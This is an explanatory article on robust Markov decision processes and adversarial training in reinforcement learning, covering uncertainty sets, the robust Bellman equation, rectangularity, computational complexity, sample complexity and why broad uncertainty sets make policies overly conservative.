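# Robust Markov decision processes and adversarial training in reinforcement learning, and why broad uncertainty sets make policies too conservative

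## Reinforcement learning, disturbances and the worst-case objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Researchers often train agents in a simulator, because trial and error on a real robot is slow and expensive and sometimes breaks the robot. But every simulator has some errors, for example in the friction, the delay in a motor or the weight of a load. A policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that fits the simulator closely may therefore fail on the real robot.

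Robust reinforcement learning prepares policies for such mismatches. The robust Markov decision process approach optimises a policy for the worst environment in a specified set. Protagonist–adversary training instead trains the policy alongside a second policy that learns to disturb it. Both approaches require someone to choose, before training starts, how severe the disturbances can be. Limits that are too narrow leave the policy unprepared, while limits that are too wide can make it give up much of its ordinary performance to guard against conditions it will never meet.

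### A pole on a cart

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. One example is a small robot that keeps a pole upright. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page describes a simulated version, based on a problem described by Barto, Sutton and Anderson, in which a free hinge joins the pole to a cart on a frictionless track. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are a push to the left and a push to the right, both of fixed strength. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

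The transition kernel, P, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For the cart, P is determined by the physics of the cart and pole. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the pole came to be leaning. A policy, π, assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. A crude policy for the cart is to push towards the side the pole is falling to.

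Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, scores a policy by its expected discounted return:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and no cap on the number of steps, the return would be 100 if the pole never fell and about 39.5 if it fell on the fiftieth step. The notation includes P because a policy's return changes with the physics. Ordinary reinforcement learning holds P fixed and searches over π.

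### Where a disturbance enters

A disturbance is any departure from the assumed model that affects the agent. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts robust methods by what they disturb: the transition probabilities, external forces, the agent's actions or its observations. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark, also covers corrupted rewards, delays in sensing or acting, and changes in a task's appearance or goal.

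A longer pole or a sticky track changes P directly, since the same push from the same state now leads to a different state. A gust of wind is an external force, but the distinction is slight. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) points out that high friction can be treated as an extra force at the points of contact, directed against the motion. Conversely, a force that depends only on the current state and action becomes part of the kernel.

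A motor may not do what the policy commanded. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, model this in two ways. In the first, an adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α, which resembles a sudden shove. In the second, the machine executes a weighted average of the two actions, with weight 1 − α on the agent's and α on the adversary's, which resembles a steady opposing force. They prove that the replacement model is a special case of a robust MDP, provided that rewards may vary along with transitions. The cart example makes this plausible. If one push in ten is reversed, the action "push left" pushes the cart left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and a table of such probabilities is a transition kernel.

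Corrupted observations do not fit this scheme. Suppose the angle sensor reads two degrees too far to the left. The pole still responds to a push as it did before, so P has not changed, but the policy picks an action suited to a state the pole is not in. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this with an adversary that shows the policy a false state from a permitted neighbourhood of the true state s, while the environment continues from s. No single changed kernel can represent the false reading, because the reading's effect depends on the policy. It has no effect if the policy would take the same action in both states.

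An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state and depends only on the current state. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy may not exist under the strongest observation adversary. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns no reward under one, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that robustness to false readings depends on how stable a policy's actions are when its input shifts. This stability does not guarantee robustness to changed dynamics, because there the agent acts on the true state and the harm comes afterwards.

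How much a disturbance hurts depends on the task. Chen and colleagues tested two of their strongest robust policies under combined disturbances in simulation. Changed dynamics did the most damage to both a hopping robot and an arm that pushes an object. The second most damaging disturbance for the hopper was delay, which cut its score by about two thirds. For the arm, it was a displaced goal, which cut its score by a quarter.

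### The max-min objective

The nominal model P̂ is the single estimate or simulator setting that a designer starts with. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) gives factory-set approximations and simulators as typical cases. The uncertainty set 𝒫, which some papers call the "ambiguity set", is the collection of kernels around P̂ that the designer wants to prepare the policy for. Its radius is the greatest distance from P̂ that the set allows, under some stated measure of distance.

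Grand-Clément's simplest example of an uncertainty set contains every transition kernel whose entries each lie within ε of the nominal ones. If the nominal kernel P̂ gives some transition a probability of 0.90 and ε is 0.05, the set allows any probability from 0.85 to 0.95 for that transition. The designer can shrink ε for transitions that appear often in the data and enlarge it for rare ones. Sets can also be tighter, as in an example from the tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), where one unknown probability must equal exactly twice another.

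The nominal and the robust objective then read:

nominal: max over π of R(π, P̂)

robust: max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

A policy's worst-case return is its return under the kernel in the set where it does worst. The robust objective is to choose the policy whose worst-case return is highest. The worst kernel may differ between policies. For example, a policy that reacts late may do worst with a short pole, which falls quickly, while one that reacts early may do worst with a light cart, which overshoots.

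Grand-Clément describes this as a zero-sum game in which the designer first chooses π, and an adversary, often called "Nature", then chooses a kernel that stays fixed for the whole run. The game provides a guarantee even if no real adversary exists. If the true kernel lies in the set, the policy's expected return is at least its worst-case return. The guarantee does not cover kernels outside the set. Exact solutions are practical mainly for rectangular sets, in which Nature picks the worst case separately for each state or each state-action pair.

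Domain randomisation is the main alternative, and it has no worst case in it. The simulator draws new settings for each episode (masses, friction, motor strength, sensor noise, delays) and training maximises the average:

max over π of the average of R(π, P), with P drawn from a chosen distribution

*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the objective as an average return over a family of MDPs.

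The three objectives can rank the same policies differently. Suppose the pole has its ordinary weight in 95 episodes out of 100 and is heavy in the other 5. Policy A earns 100 with the ordinary pole and 20 with the heavy one, while policy B earns 80 and 60. A scores higher under the nominal objective, which counts only the ordinary pole (100 against 80), and under domain randomisation, which averages over all episodes (96 against 79). B scores higher under the robust objective, which counts only each policy's worst case (60 against 20).

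Researchers disagree about whether averaging or optimising for the worst case is the better default. Pinto and colleagues object that averaging is neutral towards risk and presupposes a known distribution over the model's parameters, and they expect many policies trained that way to fail in a different environment. Averaging also has some theoretical support. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studies controllers designed from N data samples for linear systems with quadratic costs. With a suitable sampling distribution, domain randomisation attains the best possible asymptotic rate of improvement as N grows. So does certainty equivalence, which treats the estimated model as the truth and so amounts to the nominal objective. The upper bound for robust control also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but it is looser. The paper conjectures that the gap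 is real and comes from the conservatism of robust control, but a comparison of upper bounds cannot prove this.

### The price of robustness

The nominal return of a policy is its return under P̂. The price of robustness is the nominal return lost by using the robust policy instead of the best policy for P̂. In the invented example, this price is 100 − 80 = 20, and the worst-case return rises from 20 to 60.

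An early experiment with a simulated pendulum shows the same tradeoff. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (the 2000 paper, not the later review of that name), Morimoto and Doya trained a standard and a robust controller to swing up a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The standard controller needed fewer swings on that pendulum. When they raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust controller could still swing it up.

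The return lost to robustness also depends on whether the policy can learn during execution. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a state that gives a reward and the other to a state that does not, and the uncertainty set contains two kernels that differ in which action leads to the reward. Without memory, the best worst-case policy chooses between the actions with equal probability every time. A policy with memory chooses at random only once, then chooses correctly based on the state it reached. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is about 4.74 for a policy given the kernel from the start, 4.29 for the policy with memory, and 2.37 for the policy without it.

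The return a robust policy gives up under P̂ cannot be negative, since no policy beats the best one for P̂. Yet Pinto and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues both found that policies trained with disturbances sometimes outscored ordinary ones in tests without disturbances. This is probably because the ordinary policy in such comparisons is the one the training algorithm found, which may be well short of the optimum. Tessler and colleagues suggest that disturbances act as regularisation, a constraint that keeps learning from fitting its training conditions too closely. The measured loss therefore reflects both the robust policy's caution and the effects of training.

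The extra swings are justified caution if 3 kg pendulums do turn up. A policy is conservative if it gives up return under likely conditions to guard against conditions that are implausible or cannot occur together, such as a pole that is heavy whenever it leans left and light whenever it leans right. To tell whether a policy is conservative or justifiably cautious, we need to know where the machine will work as well as how the policy behaves.

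Policies trained to maximise average rather than worst-case performance can also be too conservative. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained across widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe under all of them, and so move cautiously even on the nominal robot. But too little variation can be worse. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot's error in tracking a commanded forward speed was 0.20 m/s after training on a medium range of conditions, 0.27 m/s after a wide range and 0.35 m/s after a narrow one.

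### From H-infinity control to learned adversaries

The worst-case view came into reinforcement learning from two sources. One was H-infinity control, which engineers developed in the 1980s. They treated errors in the model as a disturbance signal and designed the controller to keep the largest possible ratio of output error to disturbance, called the gain, small. If the gain is at most g, the system stays stable under any stable modelling error with a gain below 1/g. Morimoto and Doya turned this into a learning problem with an "actor" and a "disturber". The disturber can choose disturbances of any size, but it receives a penalty that grows with their size. If the penalty is too low, no suitable policy exists.

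The other line of work came from operations research, where analysts had to estimate transition probabilities from limited data. It goes back at least to Satia and Lave in 1973. The robust MDP took its standard form in two journal articles, Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). In the technical report that preceded his article, *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), Iyengar showed that the classical solution methods carry over to rectangular uncertainty sets, and that for suitable choices of set they need only modestly more computation. He also cautioned that rectangularity is not always appropriate. In a shorter conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave an early warning that letting each probability range over its own interval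 can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

In 2017 Pinto and colleagues applied the H-infinity idea to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policies. They trained a second network to apply destabilising forces instead of specifying a set of kernels. On the inverted pendulum, this adversary pushes at the centre of the pole. The limit on its force restricts the possible disturbances, much as the radius restricts the size of an uncertainty set. At zero strength the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, while an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from doing its task.

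## How a robust Markov decision process is solved

Robust MDPs can be solved by dynamic programming, like ordinary MDPs, if the uncertainty set is rectangular. Dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This avoids checking every policy against every kernel to find the policy with the highest worst-case return. Such a search is infeasible even in small problems, because ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 deterministic policies, and an uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many kernels.

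### Rectangular sets

A transition kernel can be written as a table with one row of next-state probabilities for each state–action pair. An uncertainty set 𝒫 is sa-rectangular if Nature can choose every row separately. 𝒫 is then the product of sets 𝒫(s, a), one for each state s and action a, so any combination of permitted rows is a permitted kernel. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if Nature can choose separately for each state, but the rows for different actions in the same state may constrain one another. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular.

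Grand-Clément's test for s-rectangularity combines any two kernels in the set by taking the rows for some states from one and the rows for all other states from the other. If the resulting kernel always belongs to the set, the set is s-rectangular. A set in which the same unknown friction affects every state fails the test, because the resulting kernel could have high friction in some states and low friction in others. Rectangular sets therefore often give Nature more freedom than a real disturbance has, which is one cause of conservative policies.

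*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies s-rectangular sets in which all the actions in a state share one budget for departures from the nominal probabilities. Suppose a state has two actions, each with a nominal 0.5 chance of leading to a good state, and Nature can lower these two chances by a total of 0.1. If the policy always takes the same action, Nature applies the whole reduction to that action, and the chance of reaching a good state falls to 0.4. If the policy chooses between the actions with a fair coin, a reduction to either one takes effect only half the time, so the chance falls to 0.45.

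If each action instead has its own budget of 0.1, the set is sa-rectangular, and the chance is 0.4 whatever the policy does. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* that, in game terms, an sa-rectangular adversary sees the agent's action before it picks the probabilities. Choosing actions at random therefore doesn't help the agent.

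### The robust Bellman equation

Let v(s) be the value of state s, meaning the expected discounted return from s onwards. If the kernel is known to be P̂, the optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over the next states s′. For an sa-rectangular set, the robust version adds a minimum over the permitted rows:

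v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

For an s-rectangular set, the agent instead picks a probability x(a) for each action, and Nature then picks the rows for all the actions in that state together:

v(s) = max over x of min over P in 𝒫(s) of Σ x(a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Minimising one state at a time gives the worst-case return of the whole policy. Grand-Clément justifies this by considering Nature's problem once the policy is fixed, which is to pick a kernel that makes the return as low as possible. With an s-rectangular set, Nature picks one element of 𝒫(s) in each state, just as a deterministic policy picks one action in each state. Nature therefore faces an ordinary MDP, in which the "actions" are rows of probabilities and the reward is the agent's loss. By the standard theory of MDPs, a single kernel is worst from every starting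 state, and a Bellman equation describes its values.

The right-hand side of the robust equation turns any list of guesses v into a new list, Tv. This operation is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two lists closer together. Suppose that v and w differ by at most δ in every state. For a given action and row p, the two bracketed expressions differ by γ times a weighted average of these differences, which is at most γδ. Minimising over rows preserves this bound, because the row that is worst under w gives at most γδ more under v. The minimum under v is therefore at most γδ above the minimum under w, and the same argument holds with v and w exchanged. Similar reasoning applies to the maximum over actions, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γδ in every state.

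Because γ is below 1, T has exactly one fixed point, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. This procedure is called robust value iteration. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If a sweep changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the values before that sweep were within ε of the fixed point. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and a largest change of 1 in the first sweep, this happens within 70 sweeps by Grand-Clément's bound. The policy that is best against those values has a worst-case return within 2εγ/(1 − γ) = 0.18 of the optimum.

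The contraction argument doesn't use rectangularity, so value iteration converges even when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. But it may converge to the wrong answer, because T minimises separately in each state and so treats the set as if it were rectangular. Grand-Clément proves that s-rectangular sets are the only convex sets for which the fixed point is correct for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution.

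### The inner minimisation

Each sweep has two steps. For every state–action pair, the inner step finds the permitted row with the lowest expected next value. The outer step then picks the action for which this worst case is highest. The outer step only compares a few numbers, so most of the computation is in the inner step.

The inner problem is easiest for a total-variation ball. The total-variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, so a radius of σ lets Nature move at most σ. Moving an amount m from one next state to another changes the expected value by m times the difference between their values, so Nature does the most damage by moving probability from the next state with the highest value to the one with the lowest. If the highest-value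 state has less than σ probability, Nature takes all of it and then moves on to the second best.

If the best next state has enough probability to supply the whole of σ, the result has a simple form:

worst expected value = nominal expected value − σ × (highest value − lowest value)

If the next states with the highest value have a combined nominal probability of at least σ, the robust update is the ordinary update minus a penalty of γ times the radius times the spread of the values.

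When this condition fails, the penalty formula is too pessimistic. Suppose three next states have values 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, and the radius is 0.1. The nominal expectation is 5. Nature moves 0.05 of probability from the best state and 0.05 from the middle one to the worst, which lowers the expectation to 4.2. The formula gives 4.0 because it subtracts the full 0.1 from the best state's probability, which would make that probability −0.05.

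### A two-state example

A machine is either working (state G) or broken (state B). It earns 1 per step in G and nothing in B. Under the nominal model, it will be in G at the next step with probability 0.9 if it is in G now and 0.5 if it is in B. The agent has no choices to make yet. The discount factor is 0.9 and the total-variation radius is 0.1, so Nature can lower these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.4.

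Robust value iteration starts from v = (0, 0), with the value of G first. Nature has nothing to gain in the first sweep because both states have the same value, and the result is just the rewards, (1, 0). In the second sweep G is worth more, so Nature moves 0.1 from G to B in both rows:

v(G) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 1.72

v(B) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) = 0.36

The third sweep uses these values in the same way and gives (2.3032, 0.8136). The sweeps converge to 7.188 for G and 5.625 for B. With the nominal probabilities, the values are 8.594 and 7.031.

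Both states lose the same amount, about 1.406, which follows from the penalty form. In the limit, the values of G and B differ by 1.5625 with or without Nature's interference, so the penalty at each step is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.5625 ≈ 0.141. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that recurs at every step adds up to ten times its one-step amount.

The outer maximisation applies when there is a choice of actions. Suppose the row for B describes a quick repair, and a standard repair is also available that restores the machine with a known probability of 0.45. The quick repair is better under the nominal objective, since its nominal probability of restoring the machine is 0.5. In the second sweep of robust value iteration, the quick repair is worth 0.36 and the standard repair 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, so the robust policy switches to the standard repair and stays with it. Starting from B, this raises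 the worst-case return from 5.625 to 5.912 but lowers the nominal return by about 0.22, from 7.031 to 6.807.

### Other distances and the link to regularisation

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, without the half, so a total-variation ball is an L1 ball with twice the radius and has the same solution. An L∞ ball limits how far each single probability can move. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, describe a method that sorts the next states by value and works inwards from both ends, moving probability from one end of the list to the other until each entry reaches its limit. For n next states, the running time grows only as n log n, the same as for sorting.

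The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from the nominal row p̂ is Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/p̂(s′)). Under this divergence, Nature reweights all the next states smoothly, making the worst row proportional to p̂(s′) exp(−v(s′)/λ). The algorithm only has to find the single number λ that makes the divergence equal the radius, unless the radius is large enough for Nature to put all the probability on the worst state. A next state with zero nominal probability still has zero probability in the worst row, however bad the state is. The same radius can also allow shifts of different sizes in different rows. In the machine example, a KL radius of 0.044 lets Nature lower the chance of staying in G from 0.9 to about 0.8 and the chance of recovery from 0.5 to about 0.35.

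The penalty form connects robust MDPs with regularisation, which also subtracts a penalty from the objective. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) gives such penalties for all Lₚ balls, including L1, L2 and L∞. The L2 penalty, for example, depends on the squared deviations of the values from their mean. For s-rectangular balls, the penalty also includes a factor that measures how concentrated the policy's action probabilities are. With an L1 budget, that factor is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 1/2 for a fair coin toss between two actions, which is why the coin toss in the earlier example halved the damage.

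Penalties of this kind take little computation. Kumar and colleagues use them in a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy in steps that raise its return, and report updates about 100 times faster than those of earlier robust methods. In practice, however, the penalties leave out the requirement that probabilities be non-negative. Kumar and colleagues concede that the uncertainty set may then include "absurd models" and make policies needlessly conservative. Ho and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier regularisation method, and add that it works only if the radius shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of states.

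### When an optimal policy needs chance or memory

A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never chooses at random. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is both. Whether a robust MDP has one depends on its uncertainty set. The table covers only sets that are closed and bounded.

| Uncertainty set | What an optimal policy may need |
|---|---|
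| sa-rectangular | neither chance nor memory |
| s-rectangular and convex | chance, but no memory |
| s-rectangular but not convex | chance and memory |
| general | chance and memory, and the best policy may depend on where the agent starts |

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its kernels. The earlier example, in which memory raised the worst-case return from 2.37 to 4.29, shows why convexity matters. Its uncertainty set contains only two kernels, and a different action leads to the reward under each. If we add all the weighted averages of the two kernels, Nature can pick the midpoint, under which both actions lead to the reward half the time. Memory then can't help the policy choose a better action, so the policy with memory also earns 2.37. If we enlarge the set again to make it sa-rectangular, Nature can make both actions fail, and every policy earns zero.

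With s-rectangular sets, an optimal policy may need to choose actions at random, which can make it hard to compute exactly and to explain. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, with whole-number rewards and a discount factor of 1/2, the optimal policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. This number is irrational, so an algorithm can only approximate it with a fraction. Grand-Clément also points out that random choices are hard to explain in some applications, such as medical treatment.

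With general uncertainty sets, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts. Suppose that one unknown probability governs the transitions out of two states, and that a high value hurts the agent in one state while a low value hurts it in the other. An agent that always starts in the same one of these states can prepare for the value that is bad there. If it may start in either, no single value is worst for both, and the agent may do better with a different policy. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the best policy in one state always takes a certain action if the agent always starts there, but takes it only half the time if the agent is equally likely to start in either state.

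### Why general sets are hard

With a general uncertainty set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that no one knows how to solve quickly, including many scheduling and routing problems. Grand-Clément presents a proof by Goh and colleagues that starts from one of these, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a set of points joined by one-way links has a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

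In the proof, each of the n points becomes a state. There is only one action, and therefore only one policy. The agent starts at one of the states, called home, and earns 1 each time it is there and nothing elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that uses only the given links and in which the probabilities of moving into each state add up to 1, just as the probabilities of moving out of each state do in any kernel.

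Nature lowers the return by making the agent come home as rarely as possible, but the condition on incoming probabilities keeps the average time between visits to at most n steps. For a given average, the discounted return is lowest when the visits are evenly spaced. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and Nature can reach this minimum only if the agent comes home after exactly n steps every time. The proof shows that this is possible exactly when the links contain a round trip through all n points. Computing the worst-case return would therefore determine whether such a round trip exists.

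With four points and γ = 0.9, for example, a loop through all four gives a return of 2.91. If the links allow only two separate loops of two points each, the agent comes home every second step and the return is 5.26.

The set in this proof is convex, and a short list of linear constraints describes it. The difficulty comes from the condition on incoming probabilities, which links the rows of different states. Without that condition the set would be s-rectangular, and Nature's problem would be an ordinary MDP.

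### The cost of exact and approximate solutions

For rectangular sets, value iteration gives approximate answers quickly. Ho and colleagues reduce each update for their s-rectangular sets to a few simple projection problems, in which the algorithm finds, among the permitted rows that meet a given target, the one closest to the nominal row. In their tests, this was several orders of magnitude faster than commercial optimisation software. The running time often exceeded that of an ordinary MDP by only a logarithmic factor.

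Exact solutions are harder to compute, but two papers from 2026 resolve much of the problem for sa-rectangular sets. Both study policy iteration, which computes the exact worst-case values of the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Policy iteration is strongly polynomial if, roughly, the number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than a power of the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. In January, Asadi and colleagues proved that this holds for L∞ sets if the discount factor is fixed. They also found that an earlier claim of a polynomial bound was mistaken, because it relied on treating each corner of the uncertainty set as a separate action, and an L∞ set can have exponentially many corners.

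The May paper by Asadi and colleagues, on Lₚ sets, extends the result to L1 and therefore to total variation. It shows that for any closed and bounded sa-rectangular set, policy iteration permanently rules out at least one action in some state every N rounds, until it reaches an optimal policy. By their formula, N is about 22 with γ = 0.9 but about 459 with γ = 0.99, which is why the discount factor has to be fixed. In tests on four standard benchmarks with up to 256 states, the number of rounds stayed in the low double digits, far below the theoretical limit.

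For L2 and other Lₚ balls with a whole number p above 1, the same paper gives evidence that exact values cannot be computed efficiently. The worst case over an L2 ball involves square roots, so deciding whether the worst-case value exceeds a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. The sum and the whole number can be extremely close, and no one has found a polynomial-time method for comparing them since researchers posed the problem in 1976. This matters little in practice, because value iteration still approximates the values as closely as needed.

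### Learning a robust policy from samples

All of this assumes the nominal kernel is known. A learning agent has to estimate the kernel, and researchers measure the difficulty by how many samples the agent needs to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible. Most of the theory assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. The usual method is to estimate the nominal kernel from these samples and then run robust value iteration on the estimate.

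Early bounds suggested that learning a robust policy requires many samples. The proof in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) must bound the estimation error for all possible value functions at once, which multiplies the number of samples by the number of states. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) removed this factor for tasks of fixed length in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their result covers total-variation, chi-square and KL sets, as well as sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far probability moves.

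Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, then found the exact rate for total-variation sets, up to logarithmic factors. With S states and A actions, the numbers of samples grow as follows:

ordinary MDP: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

robust MDP: SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × the smaller of 1/(1 − γ) and 1/σ

Solving the robust problem never takes more samples than solving the ordinary one, and it takes fewer when the radius σ is large. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it takes a tenth as many.

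The penalty form suggests a reason for this surprising result. At every step Nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ, so the advantage of being in a good state does not last long. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of two states can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). This bound is about 9 in this example, compared with 100 for an ordinary MDP. When the values are closer together, errors in the estimated probabilities matter less. The saving is thus a by-product of pessimism and does not mean the resulting policy does well under the nominal model.

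The result also depends on which distance defines the uncertainty set. For sets based on the chi-square divergence, which divides each squared difference by the nominal probability, Shi and colleagues show that the robust problem can need far more samples than the ordinary one. At a radius of about 1, it needs roughly 1/(1 − γ) times as many. Rare events are a likely cause. At that radius, Nature can raise a nominal chance of 0.001 to about 0.033 but has to leave a chance of zero at zero, so the agent needs enough samples to tell a chance of 0.001 from zero.

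Recent work extends the theory to tasks without discounting, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed for total-variation sets. It also shows that the best worst-case average is at most σH below the best nominal average, where H is the most total reward that an agent can expect to gain by starting in one state instead of another. The machine with only the quick repair works 83.3% of the time under the nominal model and 66.7% under the worst kernel, a loss of 0.167 per step. Its H is 1.67, so the loss is exactly σH.

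These guarantees are for problems small enough to list every state in a table. The number of samples needed grows with the number of states, and a robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states. Such a robot needs function approximation, usually a neural network that estimates values from the state. The contraction argument no longer guarantees convergence, because fitting the network after each sweep can add errors faster than the sweep removes them. The inner minimisation also becomes difficult, because the worst next state must be found in a continuous space, and samples from the nominal simulator may include few states like it. Kumar and colleagues offer their penalties as a practical substitute for learning without a model, but their derivation also assumes finitely many states and actions.

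## Training a policy against a learned adversary

Protagonist–adversary training replaces the inner minimisation of a robust MDP with a second neural network. This network learns by trial and error which disturbances lower the protagonist's reward, so there is no need to solve for the worst-case transition probabilities in every state. The method therefore works in continuous simulators, where the states cannot be listed in a table. However, the protagonist trains only against the disturbances that its adversary finds.

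### The protagonist–adversary game

The formal model is a two-player zero-sum Markov game. At each step both players observe the state s. The protagonist picks an action a, and the adversary picks an action b from a separate set of permitted actions. The protagonist receives the reward r(s, a, b), the adversary receives −r(s, a, b), and the next state follows the distribution P(s′ | s, a, b). With μ for the protagonist's policy, ν for the adversary's and R(μ, ν) for the protagonist's expected discounted return, the objective is:

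max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν)

Recent methods, such as the one in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), still start from this game. If there are finitely many states and actions and both players may choose at random, the maximum and minimum can be swapped without changing the value. A pair of policies that attains this value is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) adds that neither player gains from memory.

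The adversary's permitted actions define an uncertainty set, although nobody writes it down. If ν stays fixed, the protagonist faces an ordinary MDP with the kernel

P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the adversary's actions b. Each adversary policy produces one such kernel, and the implicit uncertainty set is the collection of all of them. If the adversary can push a pole with any force up to F, the set contains every kernel that some rule for pushing within that limit can produce. Raising F adds kernels and removes none, so a policy's worst-case return can only fall or stay the same. If b also affects the reward directly, the set contains pairs of kernels and reward functions.

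### When the game matches a robust MDP

The adversary's policy chooses separately in each state, so the implicit set is s-rectangular. It is also convex, because the adversary may choose at random. If the adversary sees the protagonist's action before moving, it can choose separately for each state–action pair, and the set is sa-rectangular. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that, in practice, which case applies depends on whether the adversary's network receives the protagonist's action as an input. If it does, the protagonist gains nothing from choosing at random, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

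Grand-Clément rewrites an sa-rectangular robust MDP as a game in which the players take turns. When the protagonist chooses action a in state s, the game moves to an intermediate state (s, a), where the adversary picks a row of transition probabilities from the uncertainty set. Each half-step is discounted by √γ, so a full step is still discounted by γ. The adversary has more freedom here than Nature has in a robust MDP, because it can pick a new row at every visit, choose at random and base its choice on earlier moves. For discounted returns and closed, bounded uncertainty sets, this freedom doesn't help the adversary, because both players have optimal policies that use neither randomness nor memory.

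Letting the adversary change kernels during a run can make a large difference if the uncertainty set is not rectangular. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent with only one available action moves between two states and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One kernel always sends it to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and the uncertainty set contains both kernels and all their weighted averages. With γ = 0.9, an adversary that has to keep one kernel for the whole run can force the return down to about 4.99, while one that alternates between the two kernels can force it down to 0.

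A robot's mass is the same in every state, but an adversary that chooses physical parameters anew at each step can make the robot heavy in one state and light in the next. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin et al., 2024) notes that deep robust methods commonly allow such jumps. The protagonist then trains against a rectangular uncertainty set that may be larger than the designer intended.

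### What an approximate solution loses

Neural networks only approximate the equilibrium. Pinto and colleagues chose not to compute it exactly because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of actions. They instead train two policies and hope that the return approaches its equilibrium value. Tessler and colleagues prove that one of their algorithms converges when every calculation is exact, but describe the neural-network version as a heuristic.

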